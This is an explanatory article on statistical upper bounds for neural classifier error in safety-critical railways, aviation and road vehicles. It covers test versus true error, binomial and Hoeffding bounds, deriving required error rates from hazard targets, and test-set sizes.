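# Upper bounds on the error of neural classifiers: whether they can be made low enough for safety-critical use, and how much data that would take

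## What an upper bound on classification error says

A neural classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories using a neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable settings. It may sort camera images into "obstacle" and "no obstacle", or X-rays into "suspicious" and "clear". On any realistic task it will sometimes be wrong. Where a wrong answer can injure someone, the people responsible need an upper bound on the error, which limits how often the classifier is wrong, and a confidence level, which measures how far they can rely on the bound.

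Developers build a neural classifier from examples with known answers, such as photographs of railway track that people have labelled, rather than writing its rules by hand. An algorithm adjusts the network's settings until its outputs match most of the labels in these examples, called the training data. A close match on the training data proves little about new images. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (Than and Phan, 2025) lists 30 networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. One of them mislabels 3.5% of its 1.28 million training photographs and 20.3% of photographs outside that set. Developers therefore hold back some labelled examples, the test data, and count the network's mistakes on those.

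### True error and test error

*Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska, 2023) considers freight trains that run with no staff aboard and rely on cameras to spot obstacles on the track. Suppose the detector on such a train gives 10 wrong answers on 10,000 test images. Its test error, the share of wrong answers on labelled examples kept out of training, is then 0.1%.

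Safety depends on the true error, which is the probability that the classifier is wrong on a new input drawn from the conditions of use. Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, points out that nobody can observe the true error, because nobody knows the distribution of the inputs, that is, how often each combination of scene, light and weather will come up. The test error only estimates the true error, and the estimate depends on which 10,000 images happened to be in the test.

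By chance, detectors with different true errors can make the same 10 errors on a test. A worse detector, with a true error of 0.15%, would make 15 errors in an average test of this size, but 10 or fewer in about 12% of tests. A better one, with a true error of 0.06%, would make 10 or more in about 8% of tests. *Supervised Classification*, a 2017 overview, gives the typical scatter, or standard deviation, of a test error *e* on *N* examples as √(*e*(1 − *e*)/*N*). For the train's detector, this is about 0.03 percentage points, or three errors in either direction. An engineer who treated the test error as an upper bound on the true error would be wrong in nearly half of all such tests.

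### The bound and its confidence

An upper bound adds a margin to the test error. For 10 errors in 10,000 images, the standard calculation gives an upper bound of 0.17% with 95% confidence. If the true error were 0.17%, the detector would make 17 errors in an average test, and 10 or fewer in only about one test in twenty. If the true error were higher, 10 or fewer errors would be even rarer. The engineer therefore rules out any true error above 0.17% and accepts a one-in-twenty risk that the test images were unusually easy.

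An upper bound with 95% confidence comes from a procedure that gives a value at or above the true error in at least 95% of repetitions. If a hundred laboratories each drew their own 10,000 images and tested the same detector, on average at most five would get a bound that was too low, and none of those could tell from its own data. The 95% is not the probability that a particular detector's error is below the calculated bound, because the true error is fixed, though unknown, and only the draw of test images is random. For the same test results, higher confidence requires a higher bound. With 10 errors in 10,000 images, the bound is 0.17% at 95% confidence and 0.24% at 99.9%.

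Langford describes the procedure as a game in which a "learner" must commit to a classifier before a "verifier" draws the test examples. If developers instead try twenty versions of the detector on the same test images and keep the one with the fewest errors, they have selected partly for luck, and the simple bound no longer holds for the version they keep.

### Missed obstacles and false alarms

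The figure of 0.1% combines false negatives, where the detector misses an obstacle, with false positives, where it raises an alarm on clear track, although their consequences are very different. Gleirscher and colleagues analyse only the hazard from false negatives. A false positive stops a train unnecessarily, which is expensive and has risks of its own, but the train does not hit anything. *How to Learn a Model Checker* (2017), a paper on classifiers that flag unsafe states of a system, also prioritises a low false-negative rate over a low false-positive rate in safety-critical use.

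Each kind of mistake needs its own bound, estimated from only part of the data. Beleites, Neugebauer and colleagues (2012) stress in *Sample Size Planning for Classification Models* that the share of diseased patients a test recognises is estimated only from the diseased patients in the sample, however many healthy ones it includes. Likewise, the rate at which a classifier misses obstacles is estimated only from images that show one. Suppose that 1,000 of the 10,000 test images show an obstacle and that 6 of the 10 errors are misses. The miss rate is then 6 in 1,000, or 0.6%, and its upper bound with 95% confidence is about 1.2%, seven times the bound on the overall error.

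A classifier with a low overall error can still be useless. If only 10 of 10,000 test images contain an obstacle, a detector that always outputs "no obstacle" has a test error of 0.1% but misses every obstacle.

### What the guarantee covers

An upper bound limits an average over inputs drawn independently from one distribution. Every part of that phrase matters in practice.

Independent sampling means that the choice of one test image has no influence on the choice of the next. Langford calls this the "only unverifiable assumption" behind the bounds, and the rest of his argument depends on it. Video violates the assumption because successive frames are correlated, as Pai (2025) notes in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, a study of a network that detects no-entry signs while an aircraft taxis. Ten thousand frames from one afternoon's journey may contain only a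 few dozen separate scenes, and if the detector fails on one frame, it will probably fail on the neighbouring frames too.

Treating related cases as independent can make a classifier look much more accurate than it is. Beleites and colleagues trained a classifier to tell five types of cell apart using about 2,500 spectra, which are measurements of scattered light from single cells. The cells came from only a few donors and laboratory cultures, and the number of donors and cultures was the true sample size. When the researchers treated every spectrum as an independent case, the classifier recognised 91% of the cells from one line of breast cancer. When they kept spectra from the same donor or culture out of both training and test sets at once, the figure fell to 31%, compared with about 20% for guessing among five types.

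The bound limits the average error, so it does not guarantee a correct answer on any single image. As Pai emphasises, a trained network that no longer changes always gives the same answer to the same input, so it classifies a particular image either correctly every time or wrongly every time. The 0.1% describes how often the network encounters an image that it gets wrong. Than and Phan found that errors also concentrate in certain regions of the input space. A detector with a true error of 0.1% might miss every person in dark clothing at dusk, if such scenes make up less than one image in a thousand.

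The bound does not protect against an attacker, who can choose inputs instead of drawing them at random. Gleirscher and colleagues recommend searching for pairs of images that look alike to a person, such as two similar vehicles on a level crossing, where the network detects one and misses the other. Such pairs may be so rare in ordinary operation that they hardly affect the true error, but an attacker can look for them on purpose. The bound also stops holding when the conditions of use differ from those of the test, for instance after the first snow or a change of camera.

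### Two questions about data

"How much data would it take?" is an ambiguous question, because a classifier needs training data to make its error small and test data to show that the error is small. Beleites and colleagues insist that building a good model is not enough, because its performance "must also be proven". Laboratories in their field often have only 5 to 25 independent cases per class. Classifiers trained on so few cases could perform acceptably, but test results from equally few varied so much by chance that the researchers could not make out the learning curve, the relation between the number of training examples and the error reached. They estimated that a reasonably precise result requires 75 to 100 test cases, several times the number needed for training.

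The same arithmetic applies to test data for any network and any kind of image. A classifier that gets one image in 1,000 wrong will make about 10 errors on 10,000 test images. If it gets only one in 10,000 wrong, measuring its error rate equally well takes 100,000 images. A bound ten times lower therefore needs about ten times as many test images, provided the classifier's error rate is also ten times lower.

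No general rule gives the amount of training data needed to reach a target error. The amount depends on the difficulty of the task and the type of network, so developers have to measure it. *Sample Size Calculations for Developing Clinical Prediction Models* (2026) describes one common method, which is to train on a pilot set, fit a curve to the results (often an inverse power law) and extend the curve to the target. These extrapolations vary in accuracy. Under an inverse power law, if halving the error takes four times the data, cutting it to a tenth takes a hundred times the data. If halving it takes sixteen times the data, cutting it to a tenth takes ten thousand times. The error may also stop falling however much data is added, because some images do not contain enough information to determine the right answer.

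The two questions are easy to confuse because the answer to each is a number of labelled images. *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning* (Kaindl and Kramer, 2020) proposes training the classifier, computing an upper bound, and starting again with additional data if the bound is too high. The bound is meant to come from the training data, so new examples may both improve the classifier and tighten the bound. If the bound comes from test data, further training can stop lowering it. For example, a detector that makes no errors on 1,000 test images has an upper bound of 0.3% with 95% confidence. Only more test images can lower that figure, because there are no errors left for training to remove.

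Pai calculates that at least 26,393 independent samples would keep the sign detector's measured error within 1.2 percentage points of its true error, except with a probability of one in a thousand. Pai suggests that this calculation can set the size of both the training set and the test set. It is valid for the test set, but the inequality behind it requires a classifier that was fixed before the samples were drawn, and training fits the classifier to its samples. The calculation therefore does not show how many images the network needs to learn from.

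### The distance to safety targets

Upper bounds obtained in practice range from tens of percent down to fractions of a percent. Those computed from training data are at the high end. *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates* (García-Pérez, Parrado-Hernández and Shawe-Taylor, 2025) reports bounds of about 31.5% on images of handwritten digits and 74% on small photographs in ten categories, where guessing would be wrong 90% of the time. Than and Phan obtain bounds of 30% to 56% for their 30 networks, whose test errors run from 12% to 30%. Held-out test data give much lower bounds, such as the 0.17% for the train's detector. Bounds in this range are low enough for some uses. Pai's sign detector, which only backs up a pilot, may miss up to 12.4% of single images, because the system combines twelve of them. Other uses require much lower error rates. Gleirscher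 and colleagues work with a tolerable rate of one dangerous miss in ten million hours of operation. If a train met one obstacle an hour, a detector working alone could miss at most one obstacle in ten million, but the image classifiers whose published results they consulted in 2023 failed in at least 2% of cases. Showing such a low miss rate with 95% confidence would take about 30 million independent images of obstacles with no misses.

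## Working out how low the error must be

Safety targets apply to whole systems such as trains, aircraft and cars. The required error rate is the largest true error the classifier can have while the system still meets its target. It depends on how often the classifier has an opportunity to cause harm, and on what the rest of the system does when the classifier is wrong. Two engineers can start from the same target and get required error rates that differ by a factor of tens of millions because they count these opportunities differently.

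### Targets for whole systems

Most targets limit the hazard rate, which is how often the whole system fails dangerously, usually per hour of operation. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) gives the limits for large airliners and grades failures by their severity. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1136* (2015) gives the limits for electronic systems on European railways. Industrial plants use the international standard IEC 61508, which defines four levels of safety integrity. The European Union's 2022 type-approval rules give a single indicative figure for fully automated road vehicles.

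| Field | Consequence or type of function | Highest tolerated rate |
|---|---|---|
| Large airliners | Minor: slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort for passengers | about 10⁻³ per flight hour |
| | Major: much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | about 10⁻⁵ per flight hour |
| | Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to a few people | about 10⁻⁷ per flight hour |
| | Catastrophic: several deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | about 10⁻⁹ per flight hour |
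| Railways | Accident affecting very few people, with at least one death | 10⁻⁷ per operating hour |
| | Accident affecting many people, with several deaths | 10⁻⁹ per operating hour |
| Industrial control | Safety function in continuous or frequent use | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁸ per hour, depending on the level |
| | Safety function needed at most once a year | 10⁻¹ to 10⁻⁴ per demand, depending on the level |
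| Automated road vehicles | Death | 10⁻⁷ per hour of operation |

A fleet of 1,000 trains that each run 5,000 hours a year accumulates five million operating hours a year. At a rate of 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour, the fleet would have one every two years on average, compared with one every 200 years at 10⁻⁹.

The aviation figure of 10⁻⁹ comes from the certification of Concorde. According to the FAA, the British authorities put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and attributed a tenth of them to the aircraft's systems, which gave a limit of 10⁻⁷ per flight hour for all system failures together. Checking every possible hazard against that total proved impractical, so the authorities assumed that an aircraft had no more than a hundred possible catastrophic failures and gave each an equal share, 10⁻⁹. This limit applies to each kind of failure separately,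 so an aircraft with many kinds may have a higher total.

Besides a low enough probability of failure, the FAA requires that no single failure cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is, with a few narrow exceptions. On a large airliner, this would rule out a classifier whose wrong answer could by itself bring the aircraft down, however low its measured error.

The railway targets apply in full when a failure can lead to an accident without any further failure. When another safeguard would also have to fail, the European Commission permits a less demanding target if the designer demonstrates that the safeguard keeps the level of safety the same. For an obstacle detector, a fence that keeps people and cattle off the line might be such a safeguard.

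The road figure is the least legally binding of these. It is based on accident data for buses, coaches, trucks and cars in the EU, and manufacturers may use another measure if they can show that their vehicles pose no unreasonable risk compared with similar transport. A guide from the JRC, the European Commission's research centre, lists injury rates, collision rates and impact energy among the alternatives. It also notes that the 10⁻⁷ figure does not reflect the performance of careful and competent drivers, which manufacturers must take into account where data exist. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) objected to the draft rules because they let manufacturers decide what level of safety was acceptable for their own vehicles. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) added requirements for automated parking and left the 10⁻⁷ figure unchanged.

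A limit on deaths must also be converted into a limit on failures. If one in five collisions with a pedestrian were fatal, a limit of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour would allow 5 × 10⁻⁷ such collisions per hour.

### From hazard rate to error rate

Let *T* be the tolerated hazard rate per hour and *r* the number of times per hour when a wrong answer would be dangerous. With an error rate of *p*, the classifier makes *r* × *p* dangerous errors per hour on average, so the required error rate is

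*p* = *T* / *r*.

A demand is an occasion on which the classifier must be right for the system to stay safe. Suppose the target is 10⁻⁷ per hour and the camera delivers 10 frames a second. If a wrong answer on any frame is dangerous, *r* is 36,000 and the classifier may get only about three frames in a trillion wrong (3 × 10⁻¹²). If danger arises only when an obstacle appears, and one appears every 1,000 hours, *r* is 0.001 and the allowed error rate is 10⁻⁴ per demand, which is 36 million times higher.

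The two error rates also measure different things. The 10⁻⁴ limit applies to the probability that the detector fails to report an obstacle in time. The obstacle stays in view for many frames as the train approaches, so the detector can miss it in some of them and still meet the limit.

Counting errors per frame makes sense when each output of the classifier leads directly to an action, with no later check. An example is a network that steers a vehicle by classifying each frame as "left", "straight" or "right". Counting errors per demand is better suited to protective functions, such as obstacle or fire detection, which matter only when something else has already gone wrong.

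Some classifiers need both calculations, one for each kind of mistake. A car's emergency braking system can miss a pedestrian only when one is there, so the limit on misses is set per demand. But it can brake for no reason at any moment, and on a busy motorway the driver behind may not stop in time, so the limit on dangerous false alarms is calculated from the number of frames.

The frame calculation is safe but often too strict. It holds whether or not errors are independent, because the probability of at least one error in an hour cannot exceed the sum of the probabilities for the individual frames. But errors tend to come in runs. If a detector gets fifty successive frames wrong, the calculation counts fifty dangerous events where the passengers experience one. Many systems also act only after several frames give the same result, so a single wrong frame may have no effect.

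The demand calculation is only as accurate as its estimate of how often demands occur. If obstacles appear every 100 hours instead of every 1,000, the required error rate falls from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁵. The FAA limits how far a manufacturer may rely on an event being rare. For a system that protects against an event such as a cargo fire, the assessment combines the probability of the event with the probability that the protection fails. However, the manufacturer should usually assume that conditions the aircraft is designed for, such as flight in cloud, are certain to occur. A single failure that disables the fire protection must also meet the standard for a major failure, even though fires are rare.

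Multiplying the two probabilities also assumes that the event and the failure are independent, and the FAA asks manufacturers to account for any link between them. A storm that blows trees onto the track can also cover the camera lens with rain, so a miss rate averaged over all weather would understate the chance of missing a fallen tree.

Targets per hour raise a similar difficulty when the hazard exists for only part of a journey. A failure that matters only while the aircraft taxis would look rarer than it is if its probability were averaged over a long flight. The FAA therefore applies the limit per flight in such cases, so 10⁻³ per flight hour becomes 10⁻³ per flight.

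Engineers can rarely allot the whole target to the classifier, because the camera, the computer and the brakes can fail too. They divide the target among the parts with a fault tree, a diagram that traces a dangerous outcome back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. If the obstacle detector is allotted half of the 10⁻⁷, its maximum allowed error rate falls to 5 × 10⁻⁵ per demand.

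A more lenient error rate does not by itself shorten the testing. Showing a miss rate of 10⁻⁴ with 95% confidence requires about 30,000 obstacles without a miss. A train that meets an obstacle every 1,000 hours would have to run for 30 million hours to encounter that many, as long as it would take to demonstrate 10⁻⁷ per hour directly. Measuring error per obstacle instead of per hour helps because developers can place obstacles on a test track or collect images from many railways instead of waiting for a train to meet them, provided that the test obstacles resemble those met in service.

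### A worked example: no-entry signs

Pai works through the whole calculation, from safety target to test images, for the network that looks for no-entry signs while an aircraft taxis. The network is part of an emergency braking system, but the example covers only the alert that the system gives the crew. Because the alert only backs up the pilots, who watch for signs themselves, a missing alert counts as a minor failure, with a target of 10⁻³ per flight hour.

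Much of the leniency in the final result comes from this classification, which is the only part of the calculation that includes the pilots' attention. The FAA does not consider it feasible to put numbers on crew errors, so an engineer could not multiply the detector's miss rate by the probability that the pilots overlook the same sign.

In the fault tree, the budget for missed signs is 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight. Following an earlier assessment, Pai assumes that an average flight lasts four hours and involves two no-entry signs, and therefore halves the budget. The probability that the system fails to confirm a sign must then be at most 2 × 10⁻⁴ per taxi operation.

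The next step is to work out how many images the network gets of each sign. The aircraft taxis at up to 30 knots, or about 15 metres a second, and the network must be able to spot a sign from 85 metres away. If the pilot takes three seconds to react, the aircraft travels 46 metres in that time and another 20 while braking. That leaves about 19 metres for detection, which the aircraft covers in 1.2 seconds. At ten images a second, the network gets twelve images, the number Pai uses.

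The system confirms a sign if the network detects it in at least six of the twelve images, in any order. It loses the sign if the network misses it in seven or more. If *p* is the probability of a miss on one image, and the misses are independent, the probability of losing the sign follows the binomial distribution:

P(sign lost) = Σ C(12, *k*) *p*ᵏ (1 − *p*)¹²⁻ᵏ, summed from *k* = 7 to *k* = 12.

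C(12, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* of the twelve images the network misses the sign in. Setting the sum equal to 2 × 10⁻⁴ and solving for *p* gives about 0.124. The network can therefore miss a sign in about one image in eight, and the system will still miss one sign in 5,000.

The tolerable miss rate depends heavily on the rule for combining images. With the same budget, requiring seven detections would lower it to about 8%, and requiring five would raise it to about 17%. The network could miss nearly half of all images if a single detection were enough, but fewer than two in 100,000 if all twelve images required a detection. But lenient rules also let a few false detections trigger an alert. Pai leaves false detections out of the calculation and acknowledges that this makes the requirements too optimistic.

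The choice of formula also affects the allowed miss rate. Pai revises a 2024 assessment of the same system by Dmitriev and colleagues, who used a Poisson distribution and allowed a miss rate of 19% with a rule of five detections. Under the binomial formula, the probability of losing a sign with that miss rate and rule is 4 × 10⁻⁴, which is twice the budget.

The true miss rate must stay below 12.4%, but developers can only measure the rate in a test. Pai therefore requires a test result of at most 10% and asks how many images would make that result trustworthy. The answer comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of *n* independent samples is likely to stray from its true value:

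P(|test error − true error| > ε) ≤ 2e^(−2*n*ε²).

Here ε is the largest acceptable gap between the two errors. The difference between 12.4% and 10% is 2.4 percentage points, and Pai halves it as a safety margin, so ε is 0.012. The probability of a larger gap, called δ, may be at most 0.001. Rearranging the inequality gives

*n* ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²) = 7.6 / 0.000288,

which gives the 26,393 independent samples already mentioned. All of them must show a sign.

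Halving ε and setting δ to 0.001 both have a large effect on the number of samples needed, and neither choice follows from the safety target. The number of samples grows with the inverse square of ε, so about 6,600 would be enough without the halving. The value of δ is the risk that the test misleads the developers, not the rate at which the aircraft's system fails. Pai chooses 0.001 to match the order of magnitude of the safety objective, but another engineer could reasonably choose 0.05 or 0.0001.

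Pai calls the result of Hoeffding's inequality a pessimistic worst case. The inequality holds for every possible error rate, including 50%, where test results vary most. For a miss rate near 10%, the normal approximation gives a sample size of about 6,800 for the same ε and δ.

The weakest part of the derivation is the assumption that the twelve images are independent, since they are successive views of the same sign. The result depends heavily on this assumption. Even if the budget were ten thousand times smaller, at 2 × 10⁻⁸, the formula would still allow a miss rate of about 3% per image.

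Pai concedes that the assumption is false for video but defends it by arguing that it is used only to set the requirement. Verification must then use realistic, correlated image sequences and cannot rely on the binomial formula. That defence is reasonable as long as somebody checks the original limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴. Confirming that limit with 95% confidence takes about 15,000 separate encounters with a sign, with no failures. A test that showed only a miss rate below 10% on single images would not establish whether the system is safe.

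### Whether software can have a failure probability

Pai departs from established practice in aviation by assigning any failure probability to a neural network. Engineers assign such probabilities to hardware because they can estimate from experience how often parts break or wear out. Software fails because of errors in its design rather than wear, and it fails in the same way whenever the same circumstances recur.

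In its railway rules, the European Commission calls this a systematic failure and requires designers to control it through safety and quality processes whose rigour matches the target. Aviation guidelines deliberately omit failure probabilities for software, and the recommended practice is to leave software errors out of fault trees. Instead, developers must specify, review and test a program more thoroughly when its failure would have worse consequences. The FAA points out that exhaustive testing of a complex system may be impossible because nobody can list all its states.

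This position makes practical sense because programmers correct the errors they find in ordinary code, so the remaining errors are the ones nobody has found. Any figure for their frequency would be hard to justify, and a manufacturer might be tempted to rely on a favourable estimate instead of careful work.

Pai replies that a fixed program can still fail at a definite frequency if its inputs vary at random. Suppose a trained network misreads exactly those signs that are partly covered by snow. In the long run, such signs make up some share of all the signs that aircraft encounter. The failure probability is the total probability of all the inputs that the network gets wrong:

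P(failure) = Σ 1(*x*) P(*x*), summed over all inputs *x*,

where P(*x*) is the probability of meeting input *x*, and 1(*x*) is 1 if the network gets it wrong and 0 otherwise. This sum is the true error under another name.

The argument is correct as mathematics, and it applies to ordinary software too. It matters more in practice for neural networks because of how they are made. Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, name two differences from conventional programs: learning is a random process, and data rather than written instructions determine the behaviour. A developer who finds a misread sign usually has no faulty line of code to correct. The remaining errors are also common enough to measure. A few thousand images clearly reveal a miss rate of 10%, whereas a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ is too low to measure by testing.

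The car industry already separates the two kinds of failure. According to the JRC, the standard ISO 26262 covers breakdowns of hardware and electronics, while ISO 21448 covers functional insufficiencies, in which every part works as built but the design or the sensors are not good enough for the situation. A classifier's failure to recognise a pedestrian is a functional insufficiency, so a low failure rate for the computer hardware is no evidence that such errors are rare. The JRC describes several ways to estimate the risk from functional insufficiencies numerically, and recommends combining the estimates with qualitative arguments.

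Aviation may be moving in the same direction. Pai expects regulators to require both a rigorous development process and numerical targets for learned components, and cites a concept paper by the European regulator EASA as a sign of this. What evidence regulators accept is a separate question.

Part of the traditional objection still holds after Pai's reply. The failure probability depends on the mix of inputs as well as the network, so it stays constant only as long as that mix does. Pai accepts this and asks designers to describe the operating conditions carefully and to consider how long those conditions will remain stable.

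## Bounding the error with held-out test data

An engineer can check whether a classifier meets a required error rate by counting its mistakes on test data. If the examples are independent, correctly labelled and typical of the conditions of use, the engineer can calculate an upper bound on the error rate from this count without knowing how the network works inside.

### Tests without an error

Suppose a network makes no errors on *n* test images. If its true error is *p*, it gets one image right with probability 1 − *p* and all *n* right with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper bound with 95% confidence is the value of *p* at which a clean result would have a probability of exactly 5%:

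(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = −3.0. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost equal to −*p*, so the bound is

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 10,000 images without an error, for instance, the bound is 0.03%.

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, where 20 is 1 divided by the accepted risk of 0.05. For 99% confidence it becomes 4.6, and for 99.9% it becomes 6.9. Raising the confidence from 95% to 99.9% therefore takes only 2.3 times as many images, while making the bound ten times lower takes ten times as many. Kalra and Paddock (2016) note in *Driving to Safety*, a study of self-driving cars for the RAND Corporation, that the car industry sometimes accepts 50% confidence for vehicle components. The bound is then only 0.7/*n*, but a component whose failure rate is exactly at the limit has a 50% chance of passing the test.

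### Tests with some errors

If the network makes *k* errors, the bound is the value of *p* at which *k* or fewer errors would have a probability of 5%:

Σ C(*n*, *i*) *p*ⁱ (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05, summed from *i* = 0 to *i* = *k*.

This is the Clopper-Pearson bound, published in 1934. Any statistics program can solve the equation. When errors are rare, the bound is close to a constant divided by *n*.

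| Errors in the test | Upper bound, 95% confidence | Bound as a multiple of the test error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/*n* | – |
| 1 | 4.7/*n* | 4.7 |
| 2 | 6.3/*n* | 3.1 |
| 5 | 10.5/*n* | 2.1 |
| 10 | 17.0/*n* | 1.7 |
| 100 | 118/*n* | 1.2 |

The train's obstacle detector made 10 errors on 10,000 test images, which gives an upper bound on its error of 17.0/10,000, or 0.17%. With 100 errors on 100,000 images, its test error would still be 0.1%, but the bound would fall to 0.12%. More images could not bring the bound much below 0.1% unless the network improved.

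A common shortcut adds 1.645 standard deviations to the test error. For the train's detector this gives a bound of 0.15%. A detector with a true error of 0.15% would make 10 or fewer errors in about 11% of tests, so the real confidence is about 89% rather than the intended 95%. The shortcut fails when the test finds no errors, because the estimated standard deviation is then zero and so is the bound. The exact calculation errs on the safe side, with confidence usually a little above 95%, because errors come in whole numbers.

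### How many tests each error rate takes

Solving for *n* gives the size of test that would confirm a required error rate with 95% confidence.

| Required error rate | Tests with no errors | Tests with one error | Tests with ten errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 300 | 470 | 1,700 |
| 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 4,700 | 17,000 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 | 47,000 | 170,000 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 470,000 | 1.7 million |
| 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 4.7 million | 17 million |
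| 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 47 million | 170 million |
| 10⁻⁸ | 300 million | 470 million | 1.7 billion |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 4.7 billion | 17 billion |

The zero-error test needs the fewest examples, but it is hard to pass. A network whose true error equals the limit passes any test in the table only one time in twenty. To have an 80% chance of passing, a network needs a true error of about one-thirteenth of the limit if the test allows no errors, one-sixth if it allows one, and half if it allows ten. A developer who expects only a modest safety margin should plan for the test in the last column.

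Testers must also choose the column before they start. If they plan a zero-error test, see one error, and extend the test to the size that allows one, a network with an error rate exactly at the limit can pass at either size, so its chance of passing rises from 5% to 7.6%. Testers who keep extending the test until the result looks good enough increase this risk with each extension.

### Why Hoeffding's inequality gives larger numbers

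Pai's sample size for the no-entry-sign detector came from Hoeffding's inequality, which many papers on machine learning use in place of the binomial calculation. For an upper bound, only the chance that the true error exceeds the test error matters, and the inequality becomes

P(true error − test error > ε) ≤ e^(−2*n*ε²).

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 gives *n* = 3.0/(2ε²). If a network makes no errors on the test data, confirming an error rate of at most 10⁻⁶ this way takes 1.5 × 10¹² tests. The binomial bound requires 3 × 10⁶, or 500,000 times fewer.

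The difference arises because Hoeffding's inequality applies the margin needed at a true error of 50% to every error rate. If an error counts as 1 and a right answer as 0, the standard deviation of a single result is 0.5 at a true error of 50% but only 0.001 at one in a million. The binomial formula accounts for this smaller variation, so its margin is smaller when the network is almost always right.

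The choice of formula matters much less at high error rates. For 5,000 errors on 10,000 images, Hoeffding's inequality adds 1.2 percentage points to the test error and the binomial bound adds 0.8. For the train's detector, Hoeffding's inequality also adds 1.2 points, but the resulting bound of 1.3% is nearly eight times the binomial bound of 0.17%. Hoeffding's inequality is still useful for scores that can take any value between 0 and 1, such as the share of an obstacle's outline that a detector marks correctly, because the binomial formula only handles results that are either right or wrong.

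### What benchmark test sets can support

Researchers usually report results on public benchmarks, and the size of a benchmark limits how low an error bound it can support. The standard test sets for handwritten digits (MNIST) and for small photographs in ten categories (CIFAR-10) hold 10,000 images each. A network that classified all 10,000 correctly would have an upper bound of 3 × 10⁻⁴ on its error. The lowest bound possible with ImageNet's usual test set of 50,000 photographs is 6 × 10⁻⁵.

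Bounds on the error within a single category are much weaker, because each category has only a fraction of the test images. CIFAR-10 has 1,000 test images per category, so a network that recognised every truck in the test set could still miss up to 0.3% of new ones. ImageNet has 50 for each of its 1,000 categories, so a network that recognised all 50 in a category could still miss about 6% of new images in it.

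On ImageNet, the upper bound on error is still high mainly because networks make many errors, rather than because the test set is too small. A network that mislabels 20.3% of 50,000 photographs has an upper bound of 20.6%, and testing it on a million more would hardly change that. The size of the test set becomes the main limit once a network makes only a few errors.

### Choosing among networks on the same test

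The simple bound fails when developers test twenty versions of the train's detector on the same 10,000 images and keep the best. If every version has a true error just above 0.17%, each has about a 5% chance of making 10 or fewer errors, in which case it would get a bound below its true error. If the versions made unrelated mistakes, there would be a 64% chance that at least one got such a bound. Versions that share training data tend to fail on the same images, which lowers that chance by an unknown amount.

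Developers who test twenty versions of a classifier and keep one can correct for that choice with the union bound, which Pai names alongside Hoeffding's inequality. Under the union bound, the probability that at least one of several events occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities. The developers therefore divide the 5% risk that a bound fails by twenty and compute each bound with 99.75% confidence. All twenty bounds then hold together with 95% confidence, including the one for the version they keep.

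The correction is manageable as long as the list of versions is fixed in advance. If the version chosen from *m* candidates makes no errors, its bound is ln(*m*/0.05)/*n*, which is 6.0/*n* for twenty versions, 9.9/*n* for a thousand and 16.8/*n* for a million. The train's detector, which made 10 errors, would have a bound of 0.23% if it were the best of twenty versions and 0.29% if it were the best of a thousand.

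The error bound rises much faster when each test result influences the next version. The correction must then cover every network the developers might have ended up with, including those they never built. If they learn only whether each new version beat the old one, and adjust the design accordingly, a hundred rounds can produce 2¹⁰⁰ sequences of answers, each of which may lead to a different network. The zero-error bound becomes ln(2¹⁰⁰/0.05)/*n*, or 72/*n*, which is 24 times the simple one. If the developers also look at the images the network got wrong and collect similar ones for training, no practical correction exists. These are worst cases, and reuse may bias the measured error only slightly, but the developers cannot tell from the reused images how large the bias is. Nobody can count the attempts made on a public benchmark that thousands of teams have used for years.

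A second test set avoids the problem. The developers choose among versions on one set of images and keep another sealed until they have made their final choice. With 20,000 images and twenty versions, if the chosen version makes no errors, testing every version on all the images gives an upper bound of 6.0/20,000. Choosing on one half and testing the chosen version on the other gives 3.0/10,000, which is the same. With more versions, or with any redesign between tests, splitting the images gives the smaller upper bound.

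If the chosen network fails the sealed test, the developers need new images for the next attempt. Even with new images, a network just above the limit has a 5% chance of passing by luck each time, and a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. To keep the total risk at 5%, developers can allow 2.5% for the first attempt and halve the allowance for each later one. The tenth attempt then takes about 10/*p* test images without an error instead of 3/*p*.

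### Failure rates too low to test

Two papers published in 1993 argued that testing cannot confirm the failure rates that aviation requires of its most critical functions. Both concern conventional software, but their calculations depend only on whether the program's answers are right or wrong, so they apply equally to a neural network.

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a program that must have at most a 10⁻⁹ probability of failing during a ten-hour flight. If it processes ten inputs a second, it handles 360,000 per flight, so its probability of failing on each input must be at most about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵. A program at this limit would fail once every ten billion hours on average. Ten thousand copies run in parallel would take an average of 114 years to produce one failure, and one failure is too few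 for a reliable estimate. Butler and Finelli add that budgets rarely allow more than ten copies of such expensive systems.

Engineers had hoped to shorten the test by extrapolating from how a program improved with each repair. Butler and Finelli tried this with published data on six programs. In one, the probability of failure per input fell from 98% after one repair to 0.08% after six. If the trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd fault would take about 340,000 years of testing. The estimates for the other five programs range from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

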